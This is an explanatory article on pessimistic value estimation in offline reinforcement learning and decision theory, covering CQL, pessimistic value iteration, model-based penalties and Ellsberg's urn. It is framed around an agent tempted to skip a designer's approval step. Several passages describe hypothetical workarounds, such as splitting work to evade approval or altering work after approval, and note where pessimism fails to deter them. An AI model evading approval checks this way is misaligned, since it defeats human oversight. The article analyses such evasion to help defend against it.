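# Pessimistic value estimation and the avoidance of untested actions in AI agents

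## Why a value-maximizing agent is drawn to untested actions

Pessimistic value estimation is a way of choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. The agent scores each action by a low estimate of what the action would earn, and the less evidence the agent has about an action, the lower the score. Most of the practical methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, though decision theorists worked on the underlying idea earlier. The method is of interest in AI safety because an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may give that estimate to something it has hardly ever done, such as getting around a limit its designers set.

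### The basic terms

At each step an agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that fixes which action, or which probabilities over actions, it takes in each situation. A value estimate is the agent's prediction of the total future reward that follows from an action or a policy. The target of that prediction has an exact definition. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write the Q-function of a policy $\pi$ as

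$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The Q-function gives the total reward the agent would collect by starting in state $s$, taking action $a$, and following $\pi$ from then on, averaged over everything that might happen. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent has only an approximation of this function, which it learns from data, often with a neural network. The approximation is also called a Q-function. A plain maximizer takes whichever action has the highest approximate value.

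A restriction is a rule, check or barrier that designers place on what the agent may do. A workaround is an action that defeats or bypasses a restriction while the agent pursues its goal. An untested action is an action or sequence of actions about which the agent has little or no data. Researchers call these actions out-of-distribution.

Suppose an agent can either send its work through an approval step or skip the step. It has sent work for approval 400 times, with an average reward of 0.70. It has skipped the step once, and its estimate for skipping is 0.80. If the agent simply picks the action with the highest estimated value, it will skip the step.

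### Any positive gain is enough

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and an expected-utility maximizer takes the action with the highest sum. If complying with a restriction has estimated utility $u$ and a workaround has $u+\varepsilon$, the agent takes the workaround, however small $\varepsilon$ is, as long as it is above zero. This holds even when the goal is capped. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, but the AI still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, however much extra effort it takes. Restrictions tend to slow the agent down or lower its chance of finishing the job, so a maximizer with enough options will usually find a workaround with some positive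 gain, unless its utility function counts the breach itself as a loss or it expects a large enough penalty.

That argument describes an ideal agent, which trained systems match only roughly. It also depends entirely on *estimated* gains. The 0.80 in the approval example might be right, in which case skipping approval is the better choice by the agent's own measure. But there are general reasons to expect such an estimate to be too high.

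### Ignorance and chance

The reward for the next piece of approved work is uncertain because single rewards scatter around 0.70 and the agent cannot predict the next one. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself. The average reward for skipping is also uncertain, because the agent has seen only one trial. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the error bar on an average is epistemic, since it shrinks as trials accumulate while the scatter of single trials stays the same. The boundary between the two kinds depends partly on the model, because a richer model that tracks hidden causes can make apparent noise predictable.

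Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition fails unless one specifies where the data come from. In Young's counterexample, an input is either 0 or 1. A hidden fair coin flip fixes the label for input 1, and the labels for input 0 are coin flips unrelated to that one. If all the training data come from input 0, even a billion examples leave one full bit of uncertainty about the label for input 1, though observing that label once would remove it.

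The approval example has a milder version of this structure. An agent can learn the value of approved work from four hundred approved trials, but even from four million it would learn much less about what happens when work goes out unchecked. Young also treats a noisy version in which a small fraction $\eta$ of the data comes from the other region, and finds that the number of samples needed grows as $1/\eta$. With that scaling, an agent that skips approval once in 10,000 tasks needs roughly 10,000 tasks before its experience is any guide to unchecked work.

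### The highest estimate is usually too high

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) distinguishes prediction (estimating what a policy would earn) from control (finding the best policy). Errors that are harmless in prediction can do damage in control, because control involves choosing among the estimates that contain them.

Suppose every estimate is right on average. The highest of them is then still too high on average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the inequality, for a set of random scores $X_a$:

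$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a].$$

An action ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its value happens to be overestimated, so choosing the top-ranked action favors overestimated ones. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, maximization bias or, in work on experiments, the winner's curse. The same text gives a small example. From a start state, going right earns 0 and ends the episode. Going left also earns 0 but leads to a second state with many actions, whose rewards are drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left is the worse choice, but a learner may well make it, because some of its many noisy estimates for the second state will be positive and it uses the highest one to value that state.

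An agent can overestimate an option's value and still choose the best option. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, distinguishes inflated estimates from bad choices. Someone who wants to minimize regret cares about the true outcome of the option they pick, so the estimate matters only if it leads them to the wrong one. If all the estimates were equally noisy and nothing else distinguished the options, the one with the highest estimate would still be the best bet. Choosing the highest estimate becomes a problem when some estimates are far noisier than others, because poorly known options are then overrepresented at the top.

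In the approval example, suppose single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 and skipping approval truly earns 0.50 on average. The average over 400 approved trials then has a typical error of 0.015. The one-trial estimate for skipping has a typical error of 0.3 and, if rewards are normally distributed, exceeds 0.70 about one time in four. If the agent has ten ways around the approval step, each truly worth 0.50 and each tried once, the chance that at least one looks better than approval is about 95 percent, and the highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.96.

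Part of this problem can be corrected without pessimism. An agent that knows roughly what a certain kind of action earns on average can adjust a one-trial estimate toward that average. If workarounds average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between them, a single result of 0.80 shrinks to about 0.59, and the agent keeps using the approval step. If the agent assumes that they average 0.70, the same result shrinks only to 0.73, and the agent skips it. The correction is therefore only as good as the assumed average, and the agent has the least basis for assuming one when actions are untested.

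A model can overestimate the value of the action it recommends even when the data contain no noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a noise-free example in which the outcome depends on a single adjustable treatment and the fitted model has the wrong form. If the true best treatment is at the middle of the range, the model predicts that its recommended treatment will achieve 75 percent of the best achievable outcome, but that treatment yields zero. This can happen even if the model is accurate on the data it was fitted to, because optimizing against the model moves the decision to a region where the data do not constrain its predictions.

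### An action never tried keeps its error

When an agent overestimates an action's value, it ordinarily takes the action, earns less than it predicted, and revises its estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) contrasts this self-correction with offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience and makes no new trials, so the error stays.

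It also spreads. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent takes each recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$ and moves its estimate for that step toward the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. The maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including actions that appear nowhere in the records. If the network overestimates one of those, the excess goes into the target, then into the estimate for the earlier step, and from there to the steps before it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose the approval agent first has to draft its work, for no reward, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A value of 0.70 at the approval decision makes drafting worth 0.63. The value of 0.80 for skipping raises that to 0.72, so the agent now also overvalues whatever leads to a chance to skip.

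*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error and attributes it in part to missing data. When the data do not include a state and action, the estimate depends on whatever similar data exist and on how the network generalizes from them. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) shows formally that training never directly minimizes errors on out-of-distribution actions. It also reports an experiment that trained soft actor-critic, a common algorithm, on recorded expert data for a simulated running robot. The learned policy's actual returns were negative, but its value estimates were so large that the plot needed a logarithmic scale. More samples of the same kind did not eliminate the discrepancy.

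*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured the size of actions in problems where actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Recorded actions averaged around 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the edge of the feasible range. Nothing in the data constrains the value estimates there, and if they rise along even one dimension, following them upward leads to the boundary.

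Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, notes that an agent can abandon the best policy even when the dataset covers it, because some poorly covered alternative has an unrealistically high estimate. The approval agent faces this problem even though it has 400 trials of the better option.

An agent that keeps acting in the world has one advantage because it can discover that skipping was a mistake. But it can discover that a workaround was a mistake only after it has defeated the restriction, and even then it learns nothing if the reward does not reflect the damage.

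### Optimism and pessimism

An agent that learns by acting corrects an overestimate when it acts on it, but an underestimate can last forever because the agent never goes back to an action that looks bad. The classic solution is optimism, which scores each uncertain action near the top of the range that the evidence allows, so that the agent tries it and learns its value. Pessimism scores the action near the bottom of the same range. Jiang and Xie describe the two as opposites, with optimism pushing the agent beyond its current data and pessimism keeping it within that data.

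With the figures above, and a margin of two typical errors either way, approved work is worth between 0.67 and 0.73. Skipping could be worth as little as 0.20, or far more than approval has ever averaged. The optimist skips. The pessimist compares 0.67 with 0.20 and sends the work for approval. (Actual methods differ mainly in how they compute the size of the deduction.)

Whether overestimation or underestimation works better depends on the environment. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) tested this by varying whether a noisy region of a simple environment was worth visiting. Overestimation drew the agent into the region, which helped when the region had high value and hurt when it had low value. Underestimation had the opposite effects. Optimism suits simulators largely because a wasted visit does little harm there. The case for pessimism about workarounds depends on the trial doing serious harm,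 or on nobody being there to learn from it.

### Pessimism, conservatism and prohibition

Pessimism is a way of scoring options that should produce conservatism, a reluctance to do new things. But a pessimistic agent can still choose something new. If approved work had averaged only 0.10, the agent would skip the step, because even the low score of 0.20 for skipping is higher. Conservatism can also come from other sources. *SMAC* (2026) lists pessimism alongside two other remedies for overestimation in offline learning, which are to train the policy to stay close to the recorded actions and to limit which actions may enter the learning target.

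A rule that forbids an action outright applies however good the evidence for the action is. Suppose the agent had skipped approval 400 times and averaged 0.80. A pessimistic agent would keep skipping approval, but an agent under an effective prohibition would not. The rule therefore has an advantage when a restriction should hold even if breaking it produces more value.

A rule covers only what its designers thought to list. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that when designers block one undesirable plan, a search for good consequences tends to find a similar plan that works for the same reason. Designers can rule this out in tic-tac-toe by checking that no other square works like the center, but in the real world, an AI that maximizes happiness and is forbidden to administer heroin will probably find another chemical. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning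 patches* adds that the replacement may be just as dangerous. An agent barred from skipping approval might split its work into pieces too small to need approval, or get the work approved and alter it afterward.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends letting an AI use only a set of approved strategies, rather than every conceivable strategy except those on a blacklist. Pessimism is something like a graded version of that, in which the agent's own experience determines how far each action is approved. If the agent has never tried splitting the work or altering it afterwards, both get low scores, whether or not any designer foresaw them. But if the agent's records already contain a workaround that brought high reward, it gets a high score, as any other familiar action with high reward would.

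## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers have developed pessimism in most detail for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent cannot check its estimates by acting. Their methods differ in how they identify poorly known actions and in how much they lower those actions' estimated values.

### The lower confidence bound

A confidence interval is a range that contains an action's true average reward with high probability. A pessimistic agent can rank actions by the bottom of that range, which is called the lower confidence bound. The range narrows with the square root of the number of trials, so about the simplest possible score is

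$$\text{score}(a) = \hat R(a) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(a)}},$$

where $\hat R(a)$ is the average recorded reward and $N(a)$ is the number of trials. Approval, with 400 trials, scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Skipping, with one trial, scores 0.80 − 1 = −0.20. The agent sends its work for approval.

If single rewards typically vary by 0.3, this penalty is a little over three times that variation. In the earlier example with ten workarounds, each tried once, the penalty reduces the chance that at least one looks better than approval from about 95 percent to less than one in a thousand. With a thousand such workarounds, the chance rises to about 6 percent, because one of them will occasionally get a very high reward by luck. A penalty that has to hold for every action at once must therefore grow with the number of actions, but only slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number.

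The penalty also determines how much evidence would change the ranking. Skipping would rank above approval if 45 skips were recorded and still averaged 0.80. An offline agent cannot collect those skips itself, so the ranking depends on what its predecessors did.

Jiang and Xie derive a guarantee for this rule in two lines. Write $R(a)$ for an action's true average reward, $R^-(a)$ for its lower bound, $a^*$ for the best action and $\hat a$ for the one with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds hold, then $R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(a^*)$, and so

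$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

The agent loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best action, however little it knows about the other actions.

The inequality also holds if we replace $a^*$ with any other action. If we substitute approval, it implies that the agent's choice is at most 0.10 worse than approval, whatever the true value of skipping. If we substitute skipping, it implies only that the agent's choice is at most 2 worse than skipping. So the rule limits how much worse the agent can do than a well-known option, but it puts no useful limit on how much the agent loses by ignoring a poorly known one.

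### Carrying the penalty through a sequence of steps

An agent that acts over many steps needs the penalty inside the calculation that passes values backward from later steps to earlier ones. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, put it there with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step and works back, computing at each step

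$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V(s')\big] - \Gamma(s,a), \qquad \hat V(s) = \max_{a}\hat Q(s,a).$$

The terms are the estimated reward, the estimated value of the next state, and a penalty $\Gamma$. With high probability, the penalty must be at least as large as the error in the first two terms for every state and action at once. The algorithm then clips values to the possible range, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the score of −0.20 for skipping becomes zero.

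When the approval agent has to draft its work first, the overestimate for skipping raises the value of drafting from 0.63 to 0.72. With the penalty, the best score at the approval decision is 0.65, which makes drafting worth 0.585 after discounting. The penalty on drafting itself, which has 401 trials, lowers that to about 0.535. The estimate for skipping no longer affects the earlier step.

Jin and colleagues' proof explains why this works. They split the shortfall of a learned policy into three parts. One comes from overestimates along the path that the learned policy takes. This is the optimizer's curse again, and they call it spurious correlation, because the same chance errors shape both the estimates and the choice of policy. Another comes from underestimates along the path that the *optimal* policy would take. The last is the loss from failing to pick the highest-scoring action, and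 it vanishes if the policy always picks it. Subtracting $\Gamma$ ensures that there are no overestimates left to exploit. In exchange, the underestimate at each step can grow to as much as $2\Gamma$. What remains is

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $V^{\pi}$ is the true value of a policy, and the average runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would visit. The learned policy's own path has dropped out of the bound. In a version of the example without discounting, if drafting and then seeking approval is the optimal policy, the two penalties of 0.05 limit the shortfall to 0.20.

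Jin and colleagues also show that this is close to the best possible. When rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case result by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. They assume only that the data come from the real environment, and the data do not have to cover it well.

### Why one well-covered policy is enough

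The policy that produced the records is called the behavior policy. Coverage describes how well those records include the states and actions that some other policy would visit. A common measure is the largest ratio between how often the policy $\pi$ would visit a state and action and how often the data contain them:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}.$$

If 2 percent of the recorded decisions are skips, a policy that always skips has $C_\pi = 50$, and a policy that always seeks approval has $C_\pi \approx 1.02$. Jiang and Xie give error bounds that grow with $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$ for $n$ records, so evaluating the skipping policy as accurately as the approval-seeking policy takes about fifty times as many records.

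Without pessimism, the bound for the learned policy contains the largest $C_\pi$ of any policy the agent could choose, which can be too large for the bound to be useful. If a task consists of 20 choices between two actions and every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, there are over a million paths, and any dataset gives at least one of them less than a millionth of its records. With pessimism, the bound contains only the $C_\pi$ of the policy one wants to match. The records must cover one good policy, but the agent does not need to know in advance which one it is. Designers who want to restrict an agent can therefore supply plenty of examples of good work within the rules without also supplying examples of every way of breaking them.

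The data's coverage limits this gain. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent inherits its coverage from the behavior policy and cannot improve it. If the target policy relies on something the data never contain, its coverage ratio is infinite, and reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

Coverage of this kind applies to single steps, so a new sequence can consist entirely of well-covered steps. For example, an agent might split a job into pieces too small to need approval. Suppose the records contain thousands of small submissions that were legitimately sent without approval, and the agent's state describes only the current piece. Every step of the workaround is then well covered, and the total penalty is small. Pessimism deters the workaround only if the state also shows that the pieces belong to the same job.

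A similar gap opens when the agent generalizes between actions. In the linear case, Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$ and use the penalty

$$\Gamma(s,a) = c\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $c$ sets the scale and $\Lambda$ adds up $\phi\phi^\top$ over the records, plus a small constant. If every action has a feature of its own, this is close to the familiar $c/\sqrt{N}$. If actions share features, experience with one of them lowers the penalty on the others. An action can then count as covered although it never appears in the data, as long as its features do. This is what makes learning possible in large problems, but it puts a lot of weight on the choice of features. If they record the length and subject of a piece of work and omit whether anyone approved it, skipping approval looks exactly as well tested as seeking it.

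### Conservative Q-learning

A linear model comes with a formula for its own uncertainty. A deep neural network does not. According to Jiang and Xie, a common shortcut applies the linear formula to the features in the network's last layer, and the guarantee is lost in the process. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took another route. Their method, CQL, never estimates uncertainty. It changes the training objective so that the Q-function comes out low on actions that the agent would like to take and the data seldom contain:

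$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which fits each estimate to its target $y$. The log-sum-exp term, $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it mostly pushes down the highest estimates. The subtracted term is the average estimate over the recorded actions, where $\beta(a|s)$ is the share of records in state $s$ that contain action $a$. Because it is subtracted, minimizing the loss pushes the estimates of recorded actions up. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of both pushes.

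Suppose again that 2 percent of the recorded decisions are skips and that the estimates start at 0.70 for approval and 0.80 for skipping. The log-sum-exp term pushes approval down with a weight of about 0.475 and skipping with a weight of about 0.525. The other term pushes them up with weights of 0.98 and 0.02, their shares of the data. The net push is about 0.505 upward for approval and the same amount downward for skipping. The ordinary error term counteracts both pushes, but only 2 percent of its weight is on skipping, so the estimate for approval barely moves while the estimate for skipping drops.

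Kumar and colleagues prove their main results for a close relative of this objective, in which the policy's own average estimate replaces the log-sum-exp term. The results all involve the same quantity:

$$D(\pi,\beta)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right).$$

It is zero if the policy chooses each action exactly as often as that action appears in the data, and positive otherwise. For a policy that always takes one action, it equals 1/p − 1, where p is that action's share of the data. Always skipping gives 49, and always seeking approval gives 0.02.

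**A lower bound on the policy's value.** Apart from sampling error, a policy's estimated value is below its true value by $\alpha D$, summed over the states the policy visits. If $\alpha$ is large enough, this gap exceeds the sampling error, and the estimate is a lower bound with high probability. For example, if the recorded averages are exact and $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimate for always skipping is 0.80 − 0.49 = 0.31. The bound applies to the policy's average value but not to every action. In the same calculation, the estimate for approval *rises* from 0.70 to 0.71. Kumar and colleagues chose this because bounding each action separately would make the estimate lower than necessary.

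The two pushes cancel out when averaged over the recorded mix of actions, so the mix keeps its value of 0.702. The value of always skipping drops from 0.80 to 0.31, so the mix goes from 0.098 behind skipping to 0.392 ahead. By the theorem, a large enough $\alpha$ always widens the gap in favor of the familiar actions, whether or not the unfamiliar action is a mistake. In this example, skipping earns more by the agent's own measure.

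**An equivalent penalty.** The policy that looks best under the final Q-function is the one that maximizes

$$J(\pi,\hat M) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi,\beta)(s)\big],$$

where $\hat M$ is the environment as the records depict it, $J$ is the return a policy earns there, and the average runs over the states that the policy visits in $\hat M$. In other words, CQL maximizes the recorded return minus a charge for departing from the behavior policy.

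For a single approval decision, this can be solved by hand. Let $p$ be the probability of skipping. The expected reward is $0.70 + 0.10\,p$, and $D$ works out to $(p-0.02)^2/0.0196$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = 0.02 + \frac{0.00098}{\alpha},$$

up to a maximum of 1. The table also gives the answer for the original records, in which one decision out of 401 was a skip.

| $\alpha$ | Best probability of skipping, if skips are 2% of the data | If skips are 1 in 401 |
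|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 13% |

The agent's behavior depends mostly on $\alpha$. At 0.1 the agent does about what its predecessors did, and at 0.001 the restriction has almost no effect. If the data contain no skips, the formula for $D$ goes to infinity in the limit for any policy that ever skips. But the theory assumes that every action appears in the data, and a trained network will assign skipping a finite value that depends on how the network generalizes.

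The penalty depends on the share of skips in the data, not their number. Two percent of 400 decisions is 8 skips, and two percent of 40 million is 800,000. A lower confidence bound would penalize skipping much less in the second case, because 800,000 trials leave little doubt about what skipping earns. CQL with a fixed $\alpha$ applies the same penalty in both, although Kumar and colleagues note that the $\alpha$ they need for a lower bound shrinks as data accumulate. CQL therefore measures how unusual an action was for the behavior policy, which is only a proxy for uncertainty about the action's value. This can be a useful safeguard, since the agent keeps leaning toward approval even after skipping has a long record of high reward. But the penalty is weak when skipping was common. If the predecessors skipped half the time, always skipping has a $D$ of only 1, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ the agent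 skips every time.

Many other methods penalize departures from the behavior policy using the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\beta$ instead of the ratio itself. Jiang and Xie call this a very weak regularizer, because the ratio can become exponentially large while its logarithm stays small. If one record in a million is a skip, CQL's $D$ for always skipping is 999,999, while the logarithmic penalty is about 14.

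### What the experiments found

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL in 2020 on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data for simulated robots on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. CQL did best where the data mixed good and bad behavior. On recordings of a walking robot that combined random and expert movements (walker2d-random-expert), it scored 91.1. Imitation, which copies the recorded actions without regard to reward, scored 0.7, and no other method in the comparison scored above 2.7. In the largest mazes, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of different recorded routes, CQL scored about 15 and every other method scored zero. The maze result also shows that a pessimistic agent can assemble familiar steps into a sequence that is not in the records.

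CQL scored lower than imitation on some tasks. On pen-cloned, in which a robotic hand with 24 joints manipulates a pen, CQL scored 39.2 and imitation scored 56.9. On expert recordings of a running robot, the scores were 104.8 and 107.0. Imitation is hard to beat when the demonstrator is consistently good, and learning from rewards then mostly adds new sources of error.

In later runs, CQL's lead over imitation shrank on some tasks. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reran both methods on many of the tasks. On walker2d-medium, which consists of recordings of a mediocre walking policy, the 2020 scores were 79.2 for CQL and 6.6 for imitation. In the new runs they were 73.3 and 70.9. Revised datasets or better-tuned imitation may explain the change. For the eight robotic-hand tasks, the paper mostly reuses the older scores,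 and the totals are nearly equal, at 93.6 for CQL and 93.9 for imitation. CQL kept a clear lead in the mazes and on most of the mixed recordings.

A smaller experiment in the 2020 paper may be more informative about untested actions than the scores. Kumar and colleagues compared the values that several methods predicted for their own policies with the returns those policies earned, using three datasets for a hopping robot. CQL's predictions were too low by between 7 and 43. Those of a variant that bounds every action separately were too low by between 23 and 157, as the theory predicts. A popular alternative trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest prediction among them. With two Q-functions, its predictions were too high by millions on two of the datasets and by 26 trillion on the third. Even with twenty, they were too high by between roughly 2,500 and 885,000. Taking the lowest estimate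 is a form of pessimism, but that estimate will still be too high if all the networks extrapolate upward.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the Q-function gave random actions higher values than recorded ones. In CQL it generally did not, but it did in BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions without constraining the Q-function. On expert data, this gap kept growing during BEAR's training, and the policy eventually got worse. So a policy can stay near the data while the Q-function still rates untested actions highly, and the agent could start choosing those actions if the constraint on the policy is later loosened.

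### A 2026 successor

Kim and Oh aim at two complaints about CQL, that its estimates are often far too low and that its performance depends heavily on $\alpha$. Their method, Conservative Peng's Q(λ), keeps the log-sum-exp penalty and changes the target $y$. Instead of looking one recorded step ahead, it follows the recorded trajectory for up to five steps and blends what happened with what the agent estimates. For step $i$ of a recorded trajectory, the target is

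$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\,Q(s_{i+1},\pi) + \gamma\lambda\big(y_{i+1} - Q(s_{i+1},\pi)\big),$$

where $Q(s_{i+1},\pi)$ is the estimated value of letting the learned policy act in the next state. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary one-step target. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the target depends more on what the behavior policy went on to earn. Repeated updates converge on the value of a mixed policy that acts like the behavior policy with probability $\lambda$ and like the learned policy otherwise.

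In the drafting example, an agent that plans to skip approval and uses its estimate of 0.80 without adjustment would rate drafting at 0.72. With $\lambda = 0.5$, half the weight goes to the recorded mix, worth 0.702, and the agent rates drafting at about 0.68. The overestimate still spreads to the earlier step, but at half strength, and a smaller penalty is enough to correct the rest.

Kim and Oh prove that, ignoring sampling error, the mixed policy's return is at least as high as the behavior policy's. They also bound its distance from the optimal policy. One part of the bound grows with $\lambda$ and with how far the behavior policy is from optimal, and the other grows with $\alpha$ and shrinks as $\lambda$ rises. A high $\lambda$ is therefore better for good data and a low $\lambda$ for poor data. In their experiments, the method matched or came within 2 percent of the best score on 22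 of 29 tasks. It scored 70.9 on pen-cloned, well above both imitation and CQL, and was much less sensitive to $\alpha$ on the walking-robot tasks. They report that the method needs slightly more computation and may lose performance on low-quality data.

A guarantee that a learned policy will match the behavior policy concerns only reward. If the recorded agents often evaded a restriction and earned high reward by doing so, a method that stays closer to their behavior will also tend to reproduce the evasion.

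### Penalties on a learned model

The methods so far learn values directly. A model-based method first learns to predict what each action leads to, and then trains a policy on simulated experience. That lets it imagine situations outside the records, where its predictions may be worthless, so it needs a penalty as well. MOPO, or Model-based Offline Policy Optimization, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, charges the agent for entering situations that its model predicts poorly. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it as a form of pessimistic value iteration, with the penalty

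$$\Gamma(s,a) = \mathrm{var}_{\hat P}\,[s'],$$

the variance of the next state under the learned model $\hat P$. If the model has seen little of what follows a skipped approval, its predictions should spread widely, and the policy learns to avoid skipping in the simulation.

Uncertainty about the next state is only loosely related to uncertainty about value. A model's predictions may vary on whether a reviewer will answer in five minutes or ten, which hardly affects the value, yet consistently show that skipping the review leads to a finished file on the server, which omits the part that matters. The variance can also include ordinary randomness. A later method, MOBILE, fixes the first problem by sampling possible next states and using the spread in their values as the penalty. The paper notes that this spread is hard to calculate exactly because the variance of values computed by a deep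 network has no closed formula, even if the predicted next states follow a normal distribution.

These penalties work only if the model's spread is wide where its predictions are wrong. If the model is confident but wrong about an untested action, that action receives no penalty.

### Optimizing against the worst plausible model

One can also do without an explicit penalty. The agent keeps every model of the environment that fits the records about as well as the best-fitting one, and rates each policy by the return it would earn in the worst of them:

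$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_D} J_M(\pi).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_D$ is the set of surviving models. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method of this type by Uehara and Sun. In the approval example, 400 trials leave only models in which approval earns about 0.70. The value of skipping varies widely across these models, so its worst-case value is very low. The caution comes from this variation and doesn't require choosing a formula for $\Gamma$. Jiang and Xie describe the same construction with Q-functions in place of models.

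The lower confidence bound is the simplest example of worst-case reasoning, since it assigns each action the lowest average reward consistent with the data. Pessimistic value iteration also assumes the worst, but it does so separately for each state and action, and these assumptions can be impossible in combination. Suppose two reviewers score a draft, one giving 0.5 and the other zero, and the records don't show which gave which. The draft earns a total of 0.5 either way, but assuming the worst of each reviewer separately gives it a value of zero. CQL fits the description most loosely, because it has no set of models and only optimizes an estimate that should lie below the policy's true value.

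The same max-min problem appears in the older study of robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards, and "robust" means that the policy has to do well for every process in a given set. Jiang and Xie explain that researchers who study robust processes take the set as given and work out how to compute the best policy, while those in offline reinforcement learning have to build the set from data and show that the result is good if the data has good coverage. Researchers who study robust processes usually also assume that the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the rest, which makes the computation manageable but leads to the same exaggeration as in the example of the two reviewers.

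Both approaches require the real environment to be in the set. If every model the agent can represent leaves out some consequence of skipping approval, the worst of those models leaves it out too. Finding the worst surviving Q-function for each policy also means solving a minimization inside a maximization, which is hard to do reliably with neural networks. Jiang and Xie report that practical versions resort to ordinary step-by-step updates, and that this breaks the guarantee.

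The agent's choice also depends on how "worst" is defined. The formula above uses the lowest return. An agent could instead minimize its worst-case *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for whichever model is true. The two goals coincide when the environment is known, but Jiang and Xie point out that they differ under pessimism. In the approval example, they lead to opposite choices. With a margin of $1/\sqrt{N}$ in both directions, approval is worth between 0.65 and 0.75 and skipping between −0.20 and 1.80. The agent's regret could therefore be as high as 1.15 if it always seeks approval and 0.95 if it always skips it. If it has to commit to one or the other, an agent that minimizes worst-case regret skips approval, while one that maximizes worst-case return seeks it, given the same evidence and margins.

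A third option is to maximize the worst-case *advantage over a reference policy*. Jiang and Xie note that the learned policy is then never worse than the reference, as long as the real environment is among the models. Suppose the reference policy is to seek approval every time. Skipping approval could turn out 0.95 worse than the reference, while seeking it cannot turn out worse, so the agent seeks approval. Designers who want this result have to pick the reference themselves, because the data do not identify which of the familiar policies is acceptable.

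## Ambiguity aversion and worst-case expected utility

Decision theorists used worst-case rules decades before offline reinforcement learning existed. The max-min rule that the field now uses grew out of an argument, based on an example with an urn, over whether a reasonable person has to act on probabilities at all.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between bets on the color of one ball drawn at random.

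| Bet | If red | If black | If yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose probability of winning they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

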